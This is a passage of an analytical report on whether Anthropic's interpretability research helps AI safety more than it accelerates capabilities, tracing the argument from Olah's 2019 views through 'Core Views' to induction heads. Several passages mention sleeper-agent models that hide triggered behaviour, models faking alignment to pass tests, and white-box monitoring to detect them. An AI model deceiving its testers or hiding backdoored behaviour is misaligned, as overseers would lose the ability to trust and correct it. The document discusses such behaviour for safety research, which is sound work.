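# Anthropic's case that its interpretability research helps AI safety more than it speeds up AI

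## Interpretability and the ways it can speed up AI development

Anthropic builds Claude, a family of AI models that is among the most capable available. It also runs a large research programme in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. Much of this work is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a model's internal computation into parts that people can understand. Anthropic classes the programme as safety research, and its leaders have long argued that AI will be safer if people know how it works.

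Understanding a machine also helps people improve it. When Anthropic announced in May 2024 that it had mapped part of the inside of one of its models, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) raised the prospect of AI programs that would be "both more useful and, with luck, less dangerous". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) lists two similar benefits: understanding better what models can do, and helping to ensure that they do what their developers intend. A company that better understands what its models can do is well placed to make them more capable. If more capable AI then arrives sooner, everyone has less time to deal with the dangers that motivated the research.

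A model's capabilities are how well it performs tasks of any kind, and a capability spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from safety research. The key question about Anthropic's interpretability programme is whether it is net safety-positive, meaning that it reduces risk by more than any resulting speed-up in AI increases it. The term is not Anthropic's. The company's two main public statements on the subject are "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023) and *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither weighs the benefit of interpretability against a possible speed-up, so readers have to make that comparison themselves, starting with what the researchers find inside a model and who can use those findings.

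### What researchers find inside a model

A language model such as Claude handles text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes an adjustment and adds it on. The list that comes out of the last layer determines which piece of text is likely to come next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the running total after layer ℓ in roughly this form:

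$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting list. The attention part of each layer (Attn) moves information between positions in the text, and the other part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. The numbers computed along the way are the model's internal activity, and they change with every input. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay fixed afterward. Engineers don't choose the weights by hand, and Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A developer can therefore record every number in a model's activity and still have little idea what the numbers mean.

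A model would be easiest to interpret if each neuron, one of the individual units whose outputs make up part of this activity, stood for one thing. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" would have a high value at the word "blue" and a value close to zero elsewhere, and forcing that value up or down would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. This second test is needed because a neuron's value could rise and fall with blue without affecting the output. Researchers did find some neurons like this, particularly in early image models, where a car detector responded when wheel detectors in an earlier layer were active. But most neurons in language models turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

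Researchers began to look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers can multiply each neuron's activity by the matching entry in the pattern and add up the results, and a large total means that the concept is present. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to the bridge's name in English and to discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Other features in the model tracked lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. Features of this kind responded to pictures as well as words.

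The usual explanation for why a network spreads its concepts out like this is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. In a network with only two neurons, the activity can be plotted as a point on a plane. Two concepts can have directions at right angles, so that reading one never disturbs the other. A third concept fits if the three directions are 120 degrees apart, but each concept then leaks into the readings for the other two at minus half its strength. This interference matters little if the three concepts rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a vast number of directions at nearly right angles, and the leakage becomes small. Anthropic's researchers have studied superposition in toy networks simple enough to understand completely, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the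 company's site for interpretability papers. Amodei treats superposition as established, but Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

To pull the concepts apart again, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. They freeze the model, record its activity on a large body of text, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each list of numbers $h$ as a much longer list $z$ and then rebuild $h$ from it. The training minimises

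$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $D(z)$ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a poor rebuild. The second penalises the use of many entries of $z$ at once, and λ sets how heavily. A list of 4,000 mixed-up numbers might become a list of 32,000 in which all but fifty are zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, and a person (or, more often now, another AI model) reads the passages that activate it most and writes a label. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet in this way. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the map had large gaps. There is also a more basic objection. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder fitted to a frozen model gives descriptions after the fact, which have no structural connection to the path by which the model makes its predictions.

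A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out a step of computation. Tracing a circuit reveals some of the model's reasoning, beyond the concepts that individual features represent. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The circuit shows that the model worked through Texas rather than memorising that Dallas goes with Austin, which the answer alone would not reveal. By April 2025 Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, out of the millions Amodei expected to exist.

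Two tools require fewer resources and don't need a map of the whole model. One is a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. To find out whether a model keeps track of grammar, for instance, a researcher records its activity on a few thousand words labelled as nouns or verbs, fits the classifier to those recordings, and tests it on new words. If the classifier sorts them correctly, the model's activity contains that information. However, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that probes can also detect properties the model never uses.

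Steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its activity. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which the public could talk to for 24 hours in May 2024. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Unlike a probe, steering shows that a pattern can affect behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the model relies on that pattern when it isn't being steered.

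### Three routes to faster AI

The ability to read and adjust a model's activity has many uses. It could bring more capable AI sooner in three main ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

The most visible way interpretability can speed up AI development is through published research. AI engineers have found many of their designs by trial and error, and a clear account of how an existing model does something can give them an idea for a better architecture or training method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists more efficient architectures as one possible benefit of understanding models. Three of the paper's co-authors, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu, give Anthropic as their affiliation, so people inside the company are aware of the possibility. Superposition is an obvious place to look for such a gain,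 because if sharing neurons lets a network of a given size hold so much, an engineer who understood the sharing might be able to arrange it better. Induction heads are a small precedent. Anthropic described this copying mechanism in 2022, and designers of a new architecture soon drew on it, though *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that episode unlikely to shorten AI timelines much. Any developer can use a published idea, including those with no interest in safety. Its influence can also often be traced, because the engineers who use it usually cite it.

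The second route needs no publication, because a developer can use the tools to find and fix faults in its own models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) collects examples from the research literature. In one, researchers read a model's internal signals of whether a statement was true, then trained the model further on those of its own answers that agreed with the signals. Afterwards, the model made fewer things up. In another, Peysakhovich and Lerer found in 2023 that language models attend more to relevant documents even when they fail to use them. The researchers used the attention readings to reorder the documents before the model answered, which improved the results. Sharkey and colleagues also discuss using interpretability to run models faster, improve training and select better training data.

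A model that makes fewer things up is both safer and more capable, and much of the second route consists of improvements like this. Amodei's long-run goal is a "brain scan" that would reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power, and also the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole". A list of cognitive weaknesses is as useful to the people planning the next training run as it is to a safety team. Outsiders will seldom learn how often a company uses its interpretability tools to plan training. Two commenters on an online post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, disagreed about this in Anthropic's case, though neither offered much evidence. One guessed that the interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. The other thought it more likely that the team chose its research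 directions with almost complete freedom.

The third route is commercial. Amodei writes that businesses keep AI out of many applications, such as high-stakes financial or safety-critical ones, because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Mortgage lenders face a legal obstacle as well, because the law requires them to explain their decisions and the models are opaque. A company that could explain its model's decisions would win some of these customers, and Amodei says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage". The revenue could then pay for computing power to train larger models. Interpretability could speed up AI development this way just by making customers trust the product more, even if it taught nobody anything about building AI. The effect is very hard to trace because computing power bought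 with this revenue can't be told apart from the rest.

### How the same tools could make AI safer

The safety benefits come from the same readings. The most direct benefit is detecting misbehaviour that a model hides. Developers normally test a model by giving it tasks and examining the output, but a deceptive model could pass such tests. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Barez and colleagues point to experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. Standard behavioural tests did not expose them, but in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the hidden behaviour from the models' internal activity. A developer could run such a detector continuously. This is white-box monitoring, which means watching a model's internal activity rather than only its outputs and written reasoning.

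Interpretability could also help to check whether alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims its developer wants, has worked. Amodei describes a trial run at Anthropic in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Amodei hopes developers can use interpretability much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see if it is working. But Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers search a sparse autoencoder's features for signs of deception and find none, the result applies only to the autoencoder, because the model may compute things that the autoencoder failed to capture.

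The remaining benefit is political. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that nobody had solid real-world evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power, because nobody could catch a model planning to do so, and that this made it hard to rally support for addressing the risk. A recording of a model's internal plan to deceive its users might persuade people who are unmoved by theoretical arguments. It could also justify a delay. Amodei suggests that if democratic countries have a lead in AI, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before going further. Sharkey and colleagues also list evidence for governance among the field's uses, along with monitoring and auditing.

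These benefits overlap heavily with the ways interpretability can speed up AI development. For example, a developer can use an internal signal of truthfulness to catch a model lying or to choose training data. Yet people who write about the risks of interpretability don't always include faster AI development among them. The risks section of the survey by Barez and colleagues has headings for false confidence, failures in deployment, attackers who exploit published findings, and money and effort that might do more good elsewhere, but it has no heading for faster progress in capabilities.

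### A test for the balance

Weighing interpretability's safety benefits against its effect on the pace of AI relies on the idea of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that protect against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this idea, the order in which technologies arrive is what matters. This suggests a simple test, which is this report's own and not Anthropic's.

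Suppose that safety tools good enough to deal with dangerous AI capabilities will be ready G months after those capabilities arrive. A piece of research brings the tools forward by s months and also brings the capabilities forward by c months. The new gap is

$$G - s + c$$

so the research narrows the gap only if s is larger than c. Amodei's description of a race between interpretability and model intelligence amounts to a worry that G is greater than zero.

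For illustration, suppose that without the research, dangerous capabilities would arrive in 36 months and the tools in 60 months, so the gap G is 24 months.

| | Capabilities arrive (month) | Tools ready (month) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| s = 6, c = 1 | 35 | 54 | 19 |
| s = 6, c = 7 | 29 | 54 | 25 |

With c at 1, the research shortens the gap by five months. With c at 7, it lengthens the gap by a month, even though the safety tools arrive on the same date in both cases. A safety team that looked only at its own progress would not notice the difference.

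The value of c has to cover all three routes, and it is easy to leave some out. Suppose published findings bring capabilities forward by one month, the developer's private use of its tools by two, and the extra revenue by four. Then c is 7, but someone who judged the research only by reading papers would put it at 1 and approve.

The commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* divided mainly over how s and c are likely to be related. One argued that understanding a network improves a person's ability to align it and their ability to strengthen it in rough proportion, so that "it's all one tech tree". On that view, interpretability had caused little spillover only because it was still too weak to do much, and the spillover would grow at about the time the tools became good enough to matter for safety. Others replied that far fewer people work on interpretability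 than on capabilities, so a published finding helps the smaller field far more, and that nobody had shown interpretability to be especially good for capabilities. Even if the first commenter is right about proportion, the effect of more research depends on the ratio, since research always narrows the gap if s is always twice c and always widens it if s is always half of c.

A writer who goes by 1a3orn, quoted in the same discussion, would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for a world in which every developer could easily look inside its models, and did so. In terms of the test, c is 6, and the preference makes sense if widely available tools are worth more than six months of safety progress. That seems plausible for tools that work well, but it's much less clear for tools that produce false confidence, which could make s negative.

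The sum should include only effects that would not have happened anyway. If another laboratory would have published the same finding two months later, the first publication is responsible for at most about two months of whatever followed, good or bad. Defenders of open research often point out that this reduces c, but it also reduces s. Amodei says that Anthropic discovered the usefulness of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", so the company can't claim their whole benefit.

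AI systems that carry out research themselves could speed up capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Researchers can test within hours whether a change makes a model better at programming, but to check whether a probe detects deception, they need examples of real deception, which are scarce.

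The test also covers only the tools that the research helps. All other safety work loses c months without gaining anything in return. If a separate team working on defences against AI-designed pathogens expects to finish ten months after AI can help to design them, it will be eleven months late in the better of the two invented cases and seventeen in the worse one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that when the development of artificial general intelligence speeds up, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so researchers can expect to make less safety progress at every level. Legislatures and regulators lose time too, and a better sparse autoencoder does little to help them pass a law faster. A piece of interpretability research can therefore narrow its own gap and still leave the world less prepared overall, if c is large enough and enough of the necessary work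 is in other areas.

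## The case up to 2023: Chris Olah's early argument and "Core Views on AI Safety"

Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder most closely associated with its interpretability work, discussed the danger of speeding up AI before the company existed. In 2019 he led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the inner workings of neural networks. That November Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who later joined Anthropic, described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long exchanges with him. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation, but Olah replied in the comments that it was a "pretty accurate description" of his views and answered objections himself.

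### Olah's bet in 2019

Hubinger lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could make AI safer. The most important was auditing, where developers could look inside a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Olah also hoped that engineers would design models more deliberately once they understood why earlier ones worked. During training, developers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. The most speculative idea was "microscope AI", a model that takes no actions and is useful because people can study what it has learned about the world.

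Deliberate design could also speed up AI, since machine-learning researchers in 2019 mostly made progress by trial and error, keeping whatever raised their benchmark scores. Hubinger's section on this worry, "Doesn't this speed up capabilities?", begins its answer with "Yes, it probably does". He wrote that Olah accepted this was partly a bad thing but was "willing to bet that the positives outweigh the negatives".

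The bet depends on whether engineers who understand their models can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. If they can, AI will advance faster, but the field will also move to deliberate design, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly. If they can't, the field gets neither the speed-up nor that benefit, but auditing would still be useful.

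Research narrows the gap G − s + c only if s is larger than c. This argument implies that a large c would come with a large s, but it doesn't show that s would be larger, and neither Olah nor Hubinger offered numbers. It also assumes that the field either adopts deliberate design as a whole or doesn't adopt it at all. A single finding could help an engineer improve one architecture while everyone else continues with trial and error. The speed-up would then come without the change in practice that was supposed to make up for it.

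A commenter called Raemon raised the related possibility that trial and error can never produce general intelligence, but moderately well-understood designs can, before anybody understands enough to align them. In that case, some understanding would be more dangerous than none. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so ignorance was unlikely to be much of a barrier. He also thought interpretability could make the fastest route to powerful AI safer, which would be a gain even if it also made that route shorter.

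Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, distrusted Raemon's scenario because it needed more assumptions than the claim that people who understand a machine are more likely to build one that does what they want. He pointed out that if the dangerous middle stage were real, researchers would have to rush through it or keep their findings secret until they could build systems that were both capable and safe. Shah took this as a sign that something was wrong with the argument. But a company can keep its findings secret, and Anthropic later did so with some of its research.

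In his own reply to Raemon, Olah argued that automated methods were so far ahead that interpretability would have to improve greatly before it could compete with them, so he expected significant safety returns to come first. "If it felt like interpretability was accelerating capabilities on the present margin", he wrote, he would be a bit more cautious about arguing this way. The best example of a capabilities gain he could think of involved checkerboard artefacts, grid-like patterns that spoiled images made by neural networks. Researchers had traced the patterns to a common operation inside the networks and could then avoid them. Olah noted that this helped make models do what people intended more than it raised benchmark scores. Given that his best example was a small gain, his optimism was reasonable in 2019.

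Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, suggested distinguishing two kinds of understanding. He thought that understanding the weights and activity of a particular trained model was great for safety, while understanding why a certain architecture or learning algorithm works well did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind to lead to the second. He explained that researchers get only one or two bits of information from most experiments, roughly whether the model got better or worse, and could learn far more from each one if they understood the resulting model. In an image model called InceptionV1, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that an engineer who wanted better perception of curvature could add neurons there.

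The example also showed how weak the effect still was. While Olah's team was thinking about where to add neurons, someone else added new layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

In 2018 Olah had also asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to give them practical steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would accelerate a lot once it could do so, "but that's also the point at which it helps capabilities". Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, was directly acknowledging the spillover. This makes his timing argument less reassuring, because interpretability would attract the most new researchers, and so make the fastest progress on safety, at about the time it started to make AI more capable.

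Others doubted the size of the benefit. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, thought the strongest objection was that people might not be able to understand powerful systems at all. He wanted to know how researchers had done at the "auditing game", an early form of the exercise Amodei later described, which used secretly flawed models. He also observed that go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. Ben Pace argued that making a system slightly more transparent doesn't make it slightly more secure. If he is right, s could stay close to zero until the tools are very good, while engineers could use partial insights as soon as they appear.

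### Why a safety company would train large models

Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped start Anthropic. The company had 17 employees when he gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, which published it in August 2021 as *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a safety company that trained large models would lead to dangerous ones sooner. His question was about acceleration from training models, not from interpretability findings, but Olah's answer became a large part of the company's later case.

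Olah mainly argued that large models were coming anyway and behaved differently from small ones. He said some of the largest language models gave false answers to questions they demonstrably could answer correctly. Small models struggled to say anything coherent, so nobody could study the problem in them. Researchers who waited for other companies' models would be one to three years behind. Those who worked at a company that trained such models, but weren't closely involved in the training, would perhaps be six months to a year behind. Olah argued that Anthropic could remove most of that delay.

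He also argued that if large models turned out to be inherently dangerous, the world would need a drastic slowdown, perhaps a moratorium on models above a certain size. He thought only research on large models could produce evidence strong enough to bring one about. Another of his arguments was that AI could do a great deal about problems such as global poverty and factory farming, so losing that opportunity might be as bad as a disaster.

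Wiblin pointed out that the balance depended on how much Anthropic sped up large models and how much it made them safer. Olah replied with a rough way to do the sum. Suppose that one laboratory devotes 5% of its work to safety and Anthropic devotes 50%, and that safety research is 20 times as effective when researchers have access to the largest models. Anthropic would then get 200 times as much safety out of each unit of total effort:

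$$\frac{0.50 \times 20}{0.05 \times 1} = 200$$

Olah presented the inputs as assumptions, and he warned that safety and capabilities work were too intertwined to separate neatly. The multiplier of 20 mattered most to him, and as evidence for it he cited earlier work at OpenAI on multimodal neurons, which respond to a concept in both pictures and written words. The team could not have done that work without a state-of-the-art model.

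The multiplier is only that large compared with researchers who lack such models. If the other laboratory also trains them, its safety staff have much of the same advantage, and the ratio falls towards ten. The calculation also measures the benefit to safety and includes almost nothing about speeding up AI. Olah did say that a laboratory's conduct mattered for races between companies, and that a flashy demonstration could draw more investment into AI than a dry technical result. He suggested multiplying by a factor for carefulness but didn't put a number on it.

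Olah said interpretability was one of the things that made Anthropic unusual, and he called it "a big bet". The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood at the time contained about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was more than 50% optimistic about closing this gap, but added that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic". He thought partial success could still help. Researchers who understood only a model's social reasoning might still be able to tell whether it was manipulating someone. Tools that caught problems only some of the time would give developers a second chance and society a better idea of how common such problems were.

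In 2021, 80,000 Hours also asked Olah how Anthropic would earn money. He thought companies were beginning to have capable models that customers couldn't rely on, partly because "nobody understands how they work", and that this was becoming the main limit on the models' economic value. He hoped there would be money in removing that limit. He also said Anthropic planned to share its safety research with the world. He didn't present either idea as a way to speed up AI.

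### The trade-off in "Core Views"

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published on 8 March 2023, made much of this reasoning the company's official position. Anthropic wrote that it expected AI to have a very large impact, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. One of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is the idea behind the gap test.

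Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable of their time, because some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how these methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that demonstrating this will require large models.

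A footnote applies this to interpretability. Anthropic writes that being able to send questions to another company's model isn't enough, and that it has to develop AI systems internally to do interpretability research. If the interpretability programme does require Anthropic to build frontier models, c includes some of whatever those models add to the pace of AI. If it doesn't, c is smaller, but the programme is no longer a reason for Anthropic to build them.

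Olah had been less strict in 2021. He recommended interpretability to researchers with small budgets, because one organisation can train a model and many others can then study it. The two positions are partly compatible, since outsiders can study a model this way only if the developer gives them its weights, and Olah wasn't sure how developers could share all of their models safely. But the need for weights supports sharing them with trusted researchers as much as it supports building another frontier model.

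Anthropic says that its need for large models creates a "difficult trade-off". It says it must try hard to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". But it also argues that if the most safety-conscious researchers are too cautious, they will only ever work on systems far behind the frontier, which will dramatically slow vital research. Anthropic says that weighing these two risks affects its governance, hiring, security and decisions about releasing models. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

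The passage is the closest "Core Views" comes to discussing capability spillover, and it is about frontier research in general. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much its work speeds up AI, say how much acceleration it would accept, or consider that an interpretability finding might help someone build a better model.

Readers responded mostly to the part about racing. Under Anthropic's cross-post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up. Another gave Anthropic credit for not releasing the first version of Claude, which it had trained in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A third commenter suspected, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, keeping a model unreleased isn't enough to stop it from influencing competitors. On the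 EA Forum, a reader of Anthropic's post asked whether the company would do the same if OpenAI and DeepMind shut down or agreed to slow their progress.

In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the document, Andy Matuschak objected that it left out the company's effect on other laboratories, including whether they would pay any attention to the safety work Anthropic published. If no other developer reads a paper, it does little for safety outside Anthropic and equally little to speed up anyone else. Matuschak also thought that a promise to hold back needed much more justification, given the "enormous net incentives to accelerate".

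### A bet on the harder scenarios

Anthropic doesn't claim to know how difficult alignment will be, so it plans for a range of scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, people can't control a system much more capable than themselves, so they must not build it.

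A pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test, including "honeypot" tests that tempt it to misbehave, may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may be playing along because it has worked out what the testers want to see. Telling these cases apart seemed to Anthropic nearly impossible with other approaches, "but merely very difficult with interpretability". Because the model behaves the same way in both cases, researchers would look for the difference in its internal computation.

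This possibility leads Anthropic to make what it calls "a big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability. The risk it means is that the research will fail, not that it will speed up AI. If the research succeeds, auditors could do something like a code review, reading through a model's reverse-engineered workings to either find unsafe parts or provide strong guarantees that there are none. The company thought it could make a lot of progress in "medium-easy" scenarios by refining techniques like Constitutional AI, but in "medium-hard" ones, success at interpretability seemed its best hope. Anthropic acknowledged that superposition made the problem harder, but it was encouraged that it had found circuits in image models and small language models. It had also found induction heads, a mechanism that seemed to account for much of in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples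 in its prompt). Outside designers were already reusing this mechanism.

A LessWrong reader asked how likely the company thought each scenario was. An Anthropic employee replied that there was no official distribution, but that views inside the company averaged out to roughly equal odds for each, with very little evidence so far to shift them. The employee said that a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that interpretability was aimed at gaps in the company's plans for such scenarios, as a high-risk, high-reward bet that "may very well not succeed in time to matter". The employee also said that Anthropic's research was then in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios, because it was easier to improve the odds there.

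Treating interpretability as a bet changes the comparison between s and c, because neither effect is certain. Let p be the probability that the research produces useful safety tools in time, and q the probability that it speeds up capabilities. The expected change in the gap is then

$$q\,c - p\,s$$

and the bet is worth making, on this measure, when the result is negative. Suppose that success would bring safety tools forward by 12 months and a spillover would bring capabilities forward by 3, and that p is 0.2. These numbers are invented. If q is also 0.2, the gap shrinks by an expected 1.8 months. If q is 0.9, it grows by 0.3 months, even though the possible benefit is still four times the possible harm.

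Olah's 2019 argument about deliberate design makes p and q roughly equal, since the gain and the harm come together or not at all. His point about timing would make p higher than q, at least for a while. But if engineers can profit from small, early findings while a detector for deception needs nearly full success, then q is much higher than p, and a small chance of a large benefit might not justify the risk. The partial successes that Olah described in 2021 would raise p, because an imperfect tool that catches some problems is far more likely to be ready in time than a complete code review.

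Two LessWrong commenters questioned the benefit for different reasons. One didn't believe that inspecting a model after training could ever provide a strong guarantee of safety, because complex systems fail in surprising ways once people start to use them. The other thought that understanding models was so important that it should come before building larger ones. This commenter cited Anthropic research in which models could barely add three-digit numbers, but slightly larger models got about 80% of the sums right. If nobody could explain jumps like that, the commenter argued, a cautious company would stop scaling and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The commenter also complained that, by spreading probability evenly over scenarios, Anthropic could answer any objection to scaling by appealing to a different scenario.

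The second objection is strong. Anthropic uses the pessimistic scenario to explain why interpretability is worth funding, but each month of acceleration also does the most harm in that scenario, so a case for the research has to count both effects there. In 2026 another reader returned to the thread and called the proposal a missed opportunity, because newer models' gains were fuzzier and harder to study than the sudden ability to do a certain kind of sum.

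### Sorting research by its aim

Anthropic divides its research into three categories. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, including work to make language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science, which includes mechanistic interpretability, studies whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. Anthropic compares the last two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that looks for holes in them.

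Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But it categorizes projects by their purpose, and other people can use the results for a different purpose. Suppose an interpretability team discovers how a model retrieves information from earlier in a text, and an engineer elsewhere uses the discovery to design a more efficient model. If Anthropic had done the engineer's work, it would count as capabilities research and the company would probably keep it private. The discovery counts as alignment science, so Anthropic could publish it under its stated rule. Anthropic does say that the boundary between alignment capabilities and alignment science is blurred for some of its work on honesty, but it doesn't mention a blurred boundary between interpretability and capabilities.

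"Core Views on AI Safety" discusses the hazards of another kind of safety research, in which Anthropic deliberately trains deception and similar dangerous tendencies into small models to study them. Anthropic warns that doing this with more powerful models would carry "obvious risks", and says that it doesn't plan to do so with any model capable of serious harm. The section on interpretability contains no comparable warning.

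Within the first weeks, a LessWrong reader noticed the gap in the publication rule and suggested that Anthropic should perhaps keep more of its interpretability research private, since designers of a new architecture had just credited such work with helping them. Olah replied for Anthropic, "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish." He said the company judged each release separately, "weighing expected safety benefit against capabilities/acceleratory risk", and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe to publish.

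This goes well beyond "Core Views". Olah confirmed that interpretability papers were not automatically exempt and that Anthropic compared something like s and c before releasing research. His reason for withholding the details is plausible, because a list of findings judged too useful to publish would show competitors where to look. But without those details, outsiders cannot check the judgements or know whether the company has ever held back an interpretability result. Reviewing publications also does not address the private use of interpretability to improve Claude, or the revenue that better-understood models might bring in.

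Anthropic comes closer to defending a spillover when it discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF makes models more pleasant and useful, and so more valuable, which is why people in AI safety had long argued about whether it was "really" safety research. Anthropic believes it was, because later safety methods, including Constitutional AI, would not have been possible without it. More honest models can also help people with alignment research. And if developers see that alignment work makes their products more valuable, they may invest more in safety and in detecting failures.

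The company makes this argument about alignment capabilities but doesn't extend it to interpretability, though it easily could. The researchers Olah questioned in 2018 wanted tools that would improve their models, and such tools might draw them into work that also made AI safer. But the same improvements would make AI more capable, so the commercial appeal that increases s would also increase c. Anthropic partly acknowledges this for its alignment work as a whole. It writes that in optimistic scenarios that work will probably "speed the pace at which advanced AI can have genuinely beneficial uses", which it counts as a benefit because catastrophe is unlikely in those scenarios anyway. It doesn't say what harm the same speed-up would do in the harder scenarios, where it is betting on interpretability. The LessWrong reader who asked about publication thought RLHF itself was a reason for caution,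 and that Anthropic should consider keeping some alignment capabilities research private as well.

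## A finding about language models reused to design new ones, 2022–2024

The clearest candidate for an Anthropic interpretability finding that also advanced AI capabilities dates from March 2022. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described a copying mechanism that forms inside language models during training. They argued that it might explain most in-context learning, which they defined broadly as any improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. By the end of 2022, researchers at Stanford had turned the mechanism into a test for new architectures, and two related designs followed in 2023.

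### How an induction head copies

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position in a text, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The head computes each score by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query computed from the current position and a key computed from the position being scored.

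Induction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a model has read "Ada Quill met Ben and Ada", and each word is one token, the unit of text that the model processes. The first head copies the previous token into each position, as a kind of tag:

| Position | Token | Tag from the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none |
| 2 | Quill | Ada |
| 3 | met | Quill |
| 4 | Ben | met |
| 5 | and | Ben |
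| 6 | Ada | and |

At position 6, the second head computes its query from the current token, "Ada", and its keys from the tags. The best match is position 2, which has the tag "Ada" and the token "Quill". The head copies "Quill" forward, and the model gives it a higher probability of coming next. If $x_i$ is the token at position i, the second head attends strongly from position i to an earlier position j when

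$$x_i = x_{j-1}$$

This rule works even for a name that never appeared in the training data, because it doesn't depend on any particular word. It normally requires at least two layers, because the second head can't use the tags until the first head has written them.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models repeated random sequences of tokens. A head qualified if, when a token reappeared, it attended to the token that had followed it the first time and made the model more likely to predict that token again. Because the sequences were random, the model couldn't rely on memorised facts or phrases.

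### How much of in-context learning it explains

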